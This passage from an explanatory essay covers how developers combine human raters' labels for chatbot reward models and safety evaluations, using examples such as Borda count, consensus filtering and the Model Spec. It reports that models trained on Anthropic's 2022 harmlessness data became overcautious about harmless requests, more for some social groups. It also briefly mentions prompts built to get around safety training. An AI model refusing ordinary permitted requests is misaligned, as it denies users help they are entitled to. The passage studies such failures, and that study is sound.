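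and the method does the same calculation for "harmless". Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The accurate rater calls a response harmful, and the other two call it harmless. If half of all items are harmful, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072 for harmful and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for harmless. The response is therefore harmful with a probability of 80%, although the majority said otherwise. If only 10% of items are harmful, the same answers give a probability of 31%.

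The method assumes that every item has one correct label and that, given this label, raters make independent mistakes. Like the reliability weights described earlier, the error rates it estimates for raters depend mostly on who agrees with whom, so it will discount a rater who notices missing warnings that most others overlook.

Even when the method works well, its labels only approximate the truth, as Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. Suppose the combined labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier would match 90% of the labels. So would a classifier that makes the same mistakes as the labels and gets another 10% of items wrong, although its true accuracy is only 80%.

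### Scoring a model against one rater at a time

Developers usually test a classifier by comparing its labels with the raters' majority vote. Resnick and colleagues argue that developers should usually score the classifier against each rater separately and then average the scores.

Suppose 90% of raters say one comment breaks a platform's rules, and 60% say another does. Classifier X flags only the second comment, and classifier Y flags only the first. Scored against the majority vote, each classifier gets one of the two comments right. Scored against individual raters, X agrees with 10% on the first comment and 60% on the second, for an average of 35%. Y agrees with 90% and 40%, for an average of 65%. Scoring against individual raters penalises X more because it missed the more obvious violation.

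This is the right result if there is no objective answer, or if mistakes on obvious items matter more. Resnick and colleagues make an exception for tasks that have an objective answer and where every mistake is equally bad. For example, a missed tumour does a patient the same harm whether it was easy or hard to see. For such tasks, a developer should test against the real answer, such as a biopsy result. If no real answers are available, no size of panel is guaranteed to give the right result. They prove that a panel of three can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.

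Scores against individual raters look low because no classifier can agree with all the raters when they disagree with each other. In the example, a classifier that flagged both comments would score 75%, but a typical rater, scored the same way against another rater, would get 67%. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many raters' judgements must be combined to beat the classifier.

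### How a reward model combines comparisons

Training one reward model on many raters' comparisons applies a rule for combining their labels, even if the developer never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating another response.

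Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins and the scores a Bradley-Terry model would learn with A's score set to 0.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
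| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A beats each rival by a majority, but B has the highest total and gets the highest score. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer B.

Training raises a response's score if it wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if it wins less often. The scores stop changing when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. With the scores in the table, the model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time and C 82% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to B's actual total of 1.45. Since a higher score means a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, the scores must be in the same order as the total wins.

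*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the failure to choose the majority's favourite as a known fault of this kind of training. But B is a reasonable compromise, because 45% of raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

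More awkwardly, the winner depends on which other responses the developer included. Without C, A would beat B by 55% to 45% and get the higher score. C might be B with a spelling mistake, which would explain why everyone prefers B to C. Chatbots produce many such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the training procedure that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, so that adding a near-copy should barely change the scores. But somebody has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as neighbours.

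Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00. A would then win with 1.10.

### Other ways to combine comparisons

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority. A beats two others, B beats one and C beats none, so A now ranks first with the same raters.

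However, this requires enough raters on each pair to reveal the real majority. If the developer collected many comparisons like these, each from a new panel of three, the panels would prefer A to B only 57% of the time, and B would still have the higher total, about 1.43 to A's 1.15. A would take the lead only once the panels had about 19 raters.

Neither rule takes into account how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose leaving it out benefits 80% of users by 1 point each and harms the rest by 10 points each. In comparisons, 80% of users would prefer the answer without the grant, although leaving it out makes users 1.2 points worse off on average.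 Averaging honest ratings on a common scale would favour mentioning the grant, but raters may not share such a scale.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the user's income here. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They trained it on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without marking which was which, and the predicted ranges showed where the two conflicted. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, the reward model preferred harmful answers much less often when responses were chosen by the low end of the range.

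A developer can make hidden differences between raters easier to detect by giving each rater more than one comparison and recording which rater made each one. If half of the raters choose A over B, all of them may be nearly indifferent, or they may be split into two groups with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, but that two can, under certain mathematical assumptions about the raters' preferences.

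The Borda result is an idealisation that assumes unlimited comparisons, rivals drawn in the same way for every response, and a model that can give each response any score. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so adjusting them to fit one comparison can worsen the fit to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score A below B even when every rater prefers A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that reweighting the comparisons can prevent this and make the scores respect majority preferences.

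### Whether the rule changes the trained model

In the study that also compared rating scales, Ali and colleagues tested five rules for combining raters' toxicity labels. They trained the same seven models on the labels produced by each rule. The label counts in the table follow from the study's totals, except the count for full consensus, which is an estimate based on the finding that raters disagreed about 85.3% of items.

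| Rule | Labels left | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus (drop every disputed item) | About 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information and that removing it weakens training.

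The result for the mean makes this doubtful. The mean removes disagreement as thoroughly as majority vote does, since an item rated 1 and 5 has the same mean as one rated 3 and 3. Yet the mean did almost as well as keeping every rating, with about a third as many labels. The results support using every rater's answer more strongly than they support preserving the disagreement between raters.

The mean may have done better than majority vote because majority vote makes little sense with about three raters and five possible answers. If three raters chose at random, they would all give different answers 48% of the time, and majority vote would then pick one of those answers at random. This would also explain why majority vote did barely better than using one random rater. The amount of data is a less likely explanation for the gap between the mean and majority vote, because both leave one label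 per item. The gap might be much smaller with twenty raters or a yes-or-no question.

Full consensus left only about 5% as many labels as keeping every rating, so its poor result may come mostly from the lack of data. The items it kept were also unusual, since raters probably agree most easily on the mildest and most extreme responses. Separating these explanations would require training models on about 260 randomly chosen items, but the researchers report no such test.

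### Finer scales and better combining methods

The mean uses the whole scale, while majority vote uses only the most popular point. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) studied how much more a developer can learn from a fine scale by combining ratings with a more elaborate method. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about their social attitudes, on an 11-point scale. They then used answers from up to 20 of these people to predict how the other 19 answered.

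The simple method took the share of people who gave each answer and adjusted it towards a typical distribution. The elaborate method used a model trained on other questions to predict the full distribution from a few answers. The model hardly helped with yes-or-no answers, but it needed about 44% fewer people to match the simple method on a 5-point scale and about 54% fewer on the 11-point scale.

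The simple method wastes information from finer scales. Suppose a developer wants to know how many people would give a response the maximum harm rating of 5. The simple method counts only the fives, so it gives the same estimate for five ratings of 4 as for five ratings of 1. A trained model can learn that a response with several fours will probably get some fives from other people. Yes-or-no answers don't include these intermediate ratings.

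The savings depend on having enough questions with many answers to train the model, and in this study the same people answered every question. A developer with a new group of raters for each item might save less. Kagrecha and colleagues also made the coarser answers by merging points on the 11-point scale, as Ali and colleagues did with theirs, so nobody answered a yes-or-no question.

### Responses that a single winner hides

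Picking one winner per prompt can hide that raters also accepted other responses. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Twenty people in Malaysia judged chatbot responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not, so they could accept any number of the three, including none.

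For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. The researchers call the extra responses "hidden consensus". They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which one could date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia. A rule that keeps only one answer would treat the other as worse, although both are defensible.

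The 79% figure shows that raters were generous, but not that they agreed on which responses to accept. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if each rater had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one response with majority support. The written reasons raters gave are better evidence that they had thought about their answers.

Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner distorted how popular each response seemed. The first response won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, although a majority of raters accepted the first on 79 prompts and the second on 80. But 44 prompts had no clear winner, so the win counts depend on how the researchers broke ties. A rule that favoured the first response listed could produce this lead by itself.

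No reward model was trained to score every response. Only the winner was stored, although the losing responses might also have scored highly. Storing only the winner is riskier with methods that train directly on a chosen and a rejected response, because a perfectly acceptable response becomes an example of what to avoid.

### When to drop disputed items

Developers can reasonably drop disputed items when the dispute comes from a fault in the item, such as a response that was cut off or a question about an image that raters never saw. They can also drop disputed items from practice sets, which need clear examples to check whether raters understand the instructions. A test of a narrow skill can leave out disputed items too, provided the developer reports how many were dropped and doesn't claim that the score covers hard cases.

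Keeping only the items on which all raters agree is a bad idea when raters disagree because the harm is hard to see. Suppose a developer has 1,000 responses, of which 50 are obviously harmful, 50 subtly harmful and 900 harmless. Each of five raters flags 95% of the obvious harms, 60% of the subtle ones and 5% of the harmless responses, and the developer keeps only the items on which all five agree.

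| True type | Before | Kept and labelled harmful | Kept and labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious harm | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| Subtle harm | 50 | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| Harmless | 900 | 0 | 696 |

The developer keeps more than three quarters of the obvious harms and of the harmless responses, but loses over 90% of the subtle harms. A safety classifier trained on the remaining items would have almost no examples of the cases where it could help most. A test set filtered in the same way would overstate the classifier's performance. The harm rate among the kept items would be about 6%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

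With majority vote, the developer would correctly label about 34 of the 50 subtle harms. Soft labels would better preserve the distinction between subtle harms and harmless responses, because about 60% of raters would flag a typical subtle harm, compared with 5% for a harmless response. If the developer can afford more labels, they would be most useful on the disputed items.

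## Labelling value judgements

Extra labels on a disputed item help when most raters have overlooked something, such as a harm. They help much less when raters notice the same things but disagree about what the chatbot should have done.

A label is a value judgement if it depends on what is good or acceptable as well as on the facts. In the wine example, "Is response B harmful?" combines several questions, and only some of them are factual.

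| Smaller question | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does alcohol add to the tablet's sedative effect? | Factual | A pharmacist's knowledge |
| How many users who get response B drink the wine anyway? | Factual | A study of users |
| How much added risk makes a missing warning harmful? | Evaluative | No amount of further fact |
| Should a chatbot advise people about their medicines? | Evaluative | No amount of further fact |

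Suppose a study found that 5 in 100 users drink the wine after response B and only 1 in 100 after response A, but 2 in 100 skip their tablet after response A. Two raters could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the chatbot should answer. One thinks it should, because heavy sedation is the worse danger. The other thinks a company shouldn't influence what people do with their medicines when it knows nothing about their medical history.

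A single label mixes these questions. A rater may call response B harmless because she wrongly believes the mixture is safe, or because she knows it is dangerous but thinks chatbots should not interfere. The developer could correct the mistaken belief by telling her the mixture is dangerous, but could not change the other view that way.

A value judgement can be uncontroversial. Raters make one when they label workable instructions for poisoning a dog as harmful, and hardly anyone would disagree.

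### Three roles for raters

According to Coyne, someone who answers such a question for a developer may be doing one of three things. She may extend the designers' judgement, answering as they would if they had time to look at every item. She may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or she may hold authority, meaning that her answer gives the developer a reason to act because of whom she represents, even if the developer thinks she is wrong.

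The role affects nearly every part of the labelling scheme. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the wine example.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Question | Quality check | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which response fits our policy on medicines better? | Designers' own labels, or agreement between raters | One label, with differences treated as noise |
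| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, could this response lead to dangerous sedation? | Agreement between raters | Usually one label |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people want a chatbot to answer this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be allowed to answer this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

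Raters who represent a divided public ought to disagree, so a developer can't identify bad raters by their low agreement with the others. The developer can still check that raters are paying attention, for instance by repeating some items.

Suppose 100 people chosen at random consider whether the chatbot should answer the wine question, and 62 say yes, but the designers think it shouldn't. If the raters' job was to extend the designers' judgement, 62 of them got it wrong and the label is "no". If they were giving evidence about public opinion, the label is 0.62, and the designers learn that most people disagree with them but may still decide that the chatbot shouldn't answer. If the raters held authority and the group decides by majority, the label is "yes" and the designers have to train the chatbot to answer.

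Coyne thinks that being hired by a company doesn't give crowdworkers authority unless they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to let them decide. One objection is that raters have no independent authority when the designers set the questions and pay them. Coyne replies that institutions often give power to bodies they set up themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. But the law usually protects an agency from the government that created it, and a company can ignore its raters much more easily. Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly agree to let raters decide.

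Some combinations of roles are self-defeating. If a developer recruits a representative group and then drops the members who disagree with its designers, the group no longer represents the public. The roles of evidence and authority are more compatible. For example, people can accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts choose jurors at random.

OpenAI said that InstructGPT's raters were meant to extend its researchers' preferences. When hiring, it favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. It also asked candidates how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups. Coyne sees a conflict between relying on raters' own knowledge in this way and using them to extend researchers' preferences. That criticism seems harsh, since he accepts elsewhere that designers may want raters to track an independent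 standard.

OpenAI's general instructions called for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not specify whose idea of harm to use. If one rater applied company policy, another her own view and a third her guess at public opinion, the labels would mix three different measurements.

Coyne also worries about "responsibility laundering". A company might screen out raters who disagree with its staff, then tell the public that experts or representative citizens shaped its chatbot. Some of the responsibility for any harm would seem to pass to the raters, although the company had kept control.

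Coyne chooses the raters' role by asking what would make an answer correct. The right dose of a medicine doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so raters should give evidence about the facts. Whether a word is offensive depends on a community's standards, so raters should give evidence about the community's views. A chatbot's tone is largely up to the developer, so raters can extend the designers' taste.

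Coyne recommends relying on authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether a company's chatbot should state it is a separate question. Similarly, in the wine example, pharmacists can say whether the mixture is dangerous, but they have no special standing to say what chatbots should talk about.

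Coyne therefore wants a separate labelling scheme for each quality. The developer still has to decide how much each quality counts, as with rubric weights. He suggests treating this as another question for the framework, and asking whether the designers, the evidence or a representative group should settle it. This makes the choice visible but leaves it unresolved.

### Recording views or applying a policy

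Labelling schemes also differ in whether raters should give their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls labelling descriptive if it encourages raters to give their own views, and prescriptive if it asks them to apply one view that the developer has written down in a labelling policy. A researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants a classifier to enforce its rules needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate, but complain that most datasets follow neither, because their creators never decided what to do about raters' opinions.

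In prescriptive labelling, disagreement between raters shows that a rater misapplied the policy or that the policy has a gap, and the developer should find out which. In descriptive labelling, disagreement may be what the researcher wants to measure, although careless answers look the same in the data.

Descriptive and prescriptive datasets also need different resources. A descriptive dataset needs enough raters to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. A prescriptive dataset needs a policy and raters with time to learn it, which can be demanding. The Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 were 300 pages long.

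Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
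| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The published figures imply that chance agreement was similar in all three groups (67% to 71%), so the large gap in kappa isn't a side effect of one label being rarer in some groups.

Raters who received the short definition disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their personal views, which suggests that the first group also relied on their own opinions. A developer that gives raters a one-sentence definition of harm may therefore think it is applying a policy when it is collecting opinions.

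As with the scheme for classifying television violence, high agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were good.

Prescriptive labelling usually extends the designers' judgement and descriptive labelling usually represents a community, but this isn't always so. A descriptive label records an opinion, but doesn't determine whether the developer must follow it or only consider it. If someone outside the company writes the policy for prescriptive labelling, raters who apply it extend that person's judgement rather than the designers'.

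*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to data for training chatbots. Kirk and colleagues add that somebody has to choose which qualities raters judge. A developer who asks which response is more harmless has already decided that harmlessness matters, even if raters decide what the word means. They also found that projects mix the approaches. The guidelines for LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, defined safety in detail using Google's AI principles but also told raters to use their common sense.

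### Harm without a definition

Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness are the best-known case of a developer letting raters decide what a value term means. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about harm. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The other reply then counted as the better one in training.

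When the team reviewed its most active raters, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. The team kept the raters whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and didn't select them for agreement. It later found that raters and Anthropic's researchers had agreed only about 63% of the time.

Coyne classes this as a case of raters giving evidence, but it is unclear what the evidence is about. Twenty good conversationalists don't represent the public, and being interesting to talk to doesn't show special knowledge about harm. The team said it wanted to test training methods, not define harm, and a rough notion of harm may have been enough for that. But other developers then used the data to make models safer. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that they had trained more than 200 models on it by 2024.

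Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations labelled as the more harmless choice and sorted them into three categories.

| Category | What the chatbot did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Complied or expressed a harmful opinion, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

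They blame this partly on the missing definition. But a definition wouldn't have changed most of these figures, because raters had to pick one of the two replies even when both were harmful, as in the poisoned dog example.

The lack of a definition affected the prompts more clearly. Some raters asked about violent crimes, while another asked what the chatbot would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The data don't record how serious each harm is, so a comparison about soup counts as much in training as one about violence.

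Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on the data, the models became overcautious about harmless requests, more so for some social groups than for others. This unintended pattern probably came from the subjects that raters brought up when they tried to provoke harm.

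### The argument for keeping the spread of judgements

Many researchers respond to disagreement about values by saying that datasets should preserve it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Value questions have no answer that is independent of people's judgements.
2. A gold label presupposes such an answer.
3. So a dataset should keep the spread of judgements and not replace it with a gold label.

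The claim about value questions is stronger than the argument needs. People have no agreed way of finding objective answers to moral questions, and that is enough to make a gold label suspect even if such answers exist. Some philosophers think they do, and Coyne leaves room for raters to give evidence about them. The claim is most convincing for qualities such as offensiveness. If a joke offends 70% of a community, that share is the correct answer, and a soft label of 0.7 records it better than "offensive" does.

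The claim about gold labels holds for descriptive data but not for prescriptive data, where a gold label records what a policy requires. Similarly, people invented the rules of football, but a referee can correctly call a player offside without presupposing that the rules are true independently of anyone's judgement.

The conclusion also depends on having a reason to care about the disagreement. Some researchers preserve it because they expect models to learn more from it, although Ali and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) gives a different reason. It argues that researchers first treated differences between labels as noise, later treated them as a useful signal, and should now treat them as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because they express the diversity of human values. On this view, a developer should preserve disagreement even if doing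 so doesn't improve the model's performance.

Xu and colleagues mostly assert that final step. The diversity that deserves respect is people's, and storing their votes doesn't help them if the chatbot follows the majority anyway. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a developer who has stored only the winning labels can't find out later whom the chatbot serves badly. Xu and colleagues propose measuring minority regret, which is how much a minority group loses by using the shared model instead of one trained on its own preferences. This measure would need the full record of votes.

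Critics point out that a deployed chatbot has to act in one way. When a user asks about wine, it either answers or doesn't. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling but also publishes the judges' dissenting opinions so that later cases can draw on them. Similarly, a developer can act on one decision and keep a record of the disagreement behind it, though the record doesn't change anything for users in the minority until someone acts on it. The developer still has to combine the judgements eventually, and an ordinary reward model will do this by Borda count unless someone chooses another rule.

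A dataset can also preserve the views of raters who don't represent any wider group, as with the 20 raters in the 2022 data. Xu and colleagues note that developers of major models have almost stopped reporting who their raters are, so outsiders often can't check whom the raters represent.

Ali and colleagues found that the choice of raters can affect how responses about gender are rated. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were 27% higher from conservatives than from liberals, and 44% higher from Black participants than from white participants. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, which normally compares odds. If they are differences in odds, the differences in the share of raters who agree are smaller. For example, if 50% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would.

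Members of the same group also disagreed considerably with each other. Within each group defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44.

Ali and colleagues trained models on one group's ratings at a time and evaluated them with an automatic scorer. Models trained on ratings from liberals, white people and women scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on ratings from conservatives, Black people and men, respectively. The scorer may itself be closer to some groups' views than to others', so these results can't show whose judgements a chatbot should follow.

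Xu and colleagues reply that developers can borrow methods from survey research, such as recruiting with quotas and reweighting the answers. Suppose a pool has 80 men and 20 women, and 45% of the men and 50% of the women call a response toxic. The raw share is 46%, and giving men and women equal weight raises it to 47.5%. With only 20 raters in total, the share would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so for differences this small, adding raters matters more than balancing them. Reweighting also can't recover the views of a group if the pool includes none of its members.

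Even a representative group of raters can disagree only about the examples and questions the developer gives them. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 101 papers on subjective labelling with the methods of qualitative social research. In those papers, researchers nearly always fixed the labels in advance, and raters who found no suitable label could at most answer "unsure" or "neutral". Wan and colleagues recommend letting raters add their own labels, explain their choices and describe their values and experiences.

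Open questions can reveal views that a fixed form would miss. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed 1,500 free-text answers from 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, but people defined it differently. They also disagreed about whether AI systems should have guardrails, and a form that only asks which response is safer gives people who object to guardrails no way to say so.

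The responses shown to raters can also limit what their labels record. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences vary far more than the default responses of leading models do. If both responses take the same position on a moral question, a rater who objects to that position cannot record the objection by choosing between them.

Finally, some answers are non-attitudes and don't deserve preserving. But that is no reason to prefer a majority vote, which counts non-attitudes too.

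### The argument for a written policy

Developers who want raters to follow a policy can argue in the opposite direction:

1. A developer has to answer for what its model does.
2. A written policy makes labels consistent and open to criticism.
3. So raters should apply the policy.

Coyne supports the claim about responsibility. If raters extend the designers' judgement, the designers clearly remain responsible. The other roles spread responsibility and may leave nobody responsible for a harm. But being responsible for a decision doesn't give anyone the right to make it alone. A hospital is responsible for an operation and still needs the patient's consent. Coyne also warns that leaving everything to the designers risks elitism and paternalism.

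The hate speech experiment supported the claim that policies make labels consistent, but broader policies have been less successful at this. The most studied of these is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one request, a user about to present to a board wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by half.

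Three model judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then read the whole Spec and decided whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. Any two judges agreed on only about 70% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement came from different readings of the Spec's principles.

The rule for combining the judges' verdicts had a large effect on the result. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of judges found fault with all five models 9.7% of the time. When an objection from any one judge was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

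These requests were designed to be hard, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. The hate speech policy was also easier to apply, because it covered a single yes-or-no question, while the Spec covers almost anything a user might ask. A detailed policy on a narrow subject may well produce consistent labels even if a general one doesn't.

People don't clearly do better than models at applying the Spec. For *SpecEval* (2025), three crowdworkers judged whether each response complied with one statement from the Spec. The kappas between them were low, which the study attributes to most responses being compliant. Each rater agreed with the model judges at least as well as with the other raters. This suggests that a model judge could replace one of these raters, but not that the judge or the rater applies the Spec correctly.

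Judges can also agree on which model is worse while disagreeing about how often it breaks the rules. *BMMS* (2026) used three judges to test several models and got nearly the same ranking from each. But on 40 test prompts, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, violated its own specification 9, 14 or 17 times, depending on the judge. Its violation rate therefore ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, so the rate a developer publishes depends partly on its choice of judge.

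The claim that policies invite criticism is easier to accept. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a public reference point for understanding and criticising the company's approach. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But this works only if the developer publishes the policy. Facebook's moderators had very detailed written guidelines, which the public saw because of a leak.

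Even if both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to some labels. Raters who apply a policy can show whether a chatbot follows it. To learn whether the policy itself is any good, the developer needs people who are free to disagree with it.

A common objection is that raters need judgement to apply a policy's terms, so their own values still affect the labels. OpenAI gives an example from the Model Spec, which says that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the spectrum of opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that people could interpret this in many ways and so rank responses differently.

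*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) offers a partial remedy by having raters record which guideline they applied to each item. Suppose a policy requires the chatbot to warn about dangerous combinations of drugs and forbids it to give personal medical advice. One rater marks response B as a violation, citing the rule on warnings, and another marks it as compliant, citing the rule on advice. The developer can see from the citations, but not from the labels alone, that the two rules conflict, and can decide which should take priority. Raters still have to use judgement, but the developer can see where they used it and adjust the policy.

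A more worrying objection is that high agreement can hide whose values a policy contains. If 20 raters apply a policy perfectly, their kappa is 1 whether a parliament, a panel of doctors or the company's lawyers wrote the policy. The labels may then look like neutral measurements of harm when they measure conformity to the author's view of harm. Publishing the policy makes its content visible but doesn't give anyone outside the company a say, so some developers have involved the public in writing their policies.

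### Policies with public input

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges responses by written principles, which largely replace the raters' intuitions used in the 2022 data. In 2023, Anthropic tried a collective version in which members of the public helped choose the principles. *CALMA* (2025) describes how Anthropic distilled these principles from votes on Polis, an online platform for gathering opinions. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the model trained on the public's principles performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's.

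This gives people outside the company some influence, but it brings back the problem of disagreement. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out, the principles that most participants chose govern the model even when it talks to people who rejected them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that the process provides no formal guarantees and does not use established results about voting rules. For example, a group making up a third of the participants could get none of the principles it wants.

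People may also endorse a principle without foreseeing what it implies. In another project, STELA, researchers instead selected sample dialogues, had members of particular communities judge them, and derived rules from those judgements.

OpenAI also used examples in a larger exercise, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, scored ready-made rubrics and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants' rankings.

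On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If agreement means ranking two responses in the same order, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison depends on how the model interprets the Spec. The model had also been trained on human preference data, which may have affected its interpretation. Some of the 80% could therefore reflect similarities between the participants and earlier raters rather than agreement with the written policy.

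OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. Only the researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method can handle far more participants.

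OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public views but had no authority, because the company made the final decisions. OpenAI was open about this, so the exercise wasn't responsibility laundering. It also admitted that it hadn't shown the final proposals to participants, who might not have agreed that these reflected what they meant.

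The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared, and OpenAI left disagreements among participants for later research. This made it easier to propose changes to a single set of default behaviours. But when participants disagree, no single default can match everyone's view, and OpenAI still has to decide whose view to follow in the Spec.

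## Labels in safety evaluations

After a developer decides whose view of harm to follow, evaluators have to combine individual labels into a harm rate or a ranking of chatbots. The developer may use the result to decide whether to release a model, and a customer may use it to choose one.

Wrong labels distort a test result more directly than they harm training. Missing a harmful response can expose users to harm, while a false alarm can block a useful answer or delay a release. Harmful responses may be so rare that false alarms outnumber them.

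### Rare harms and false alarms

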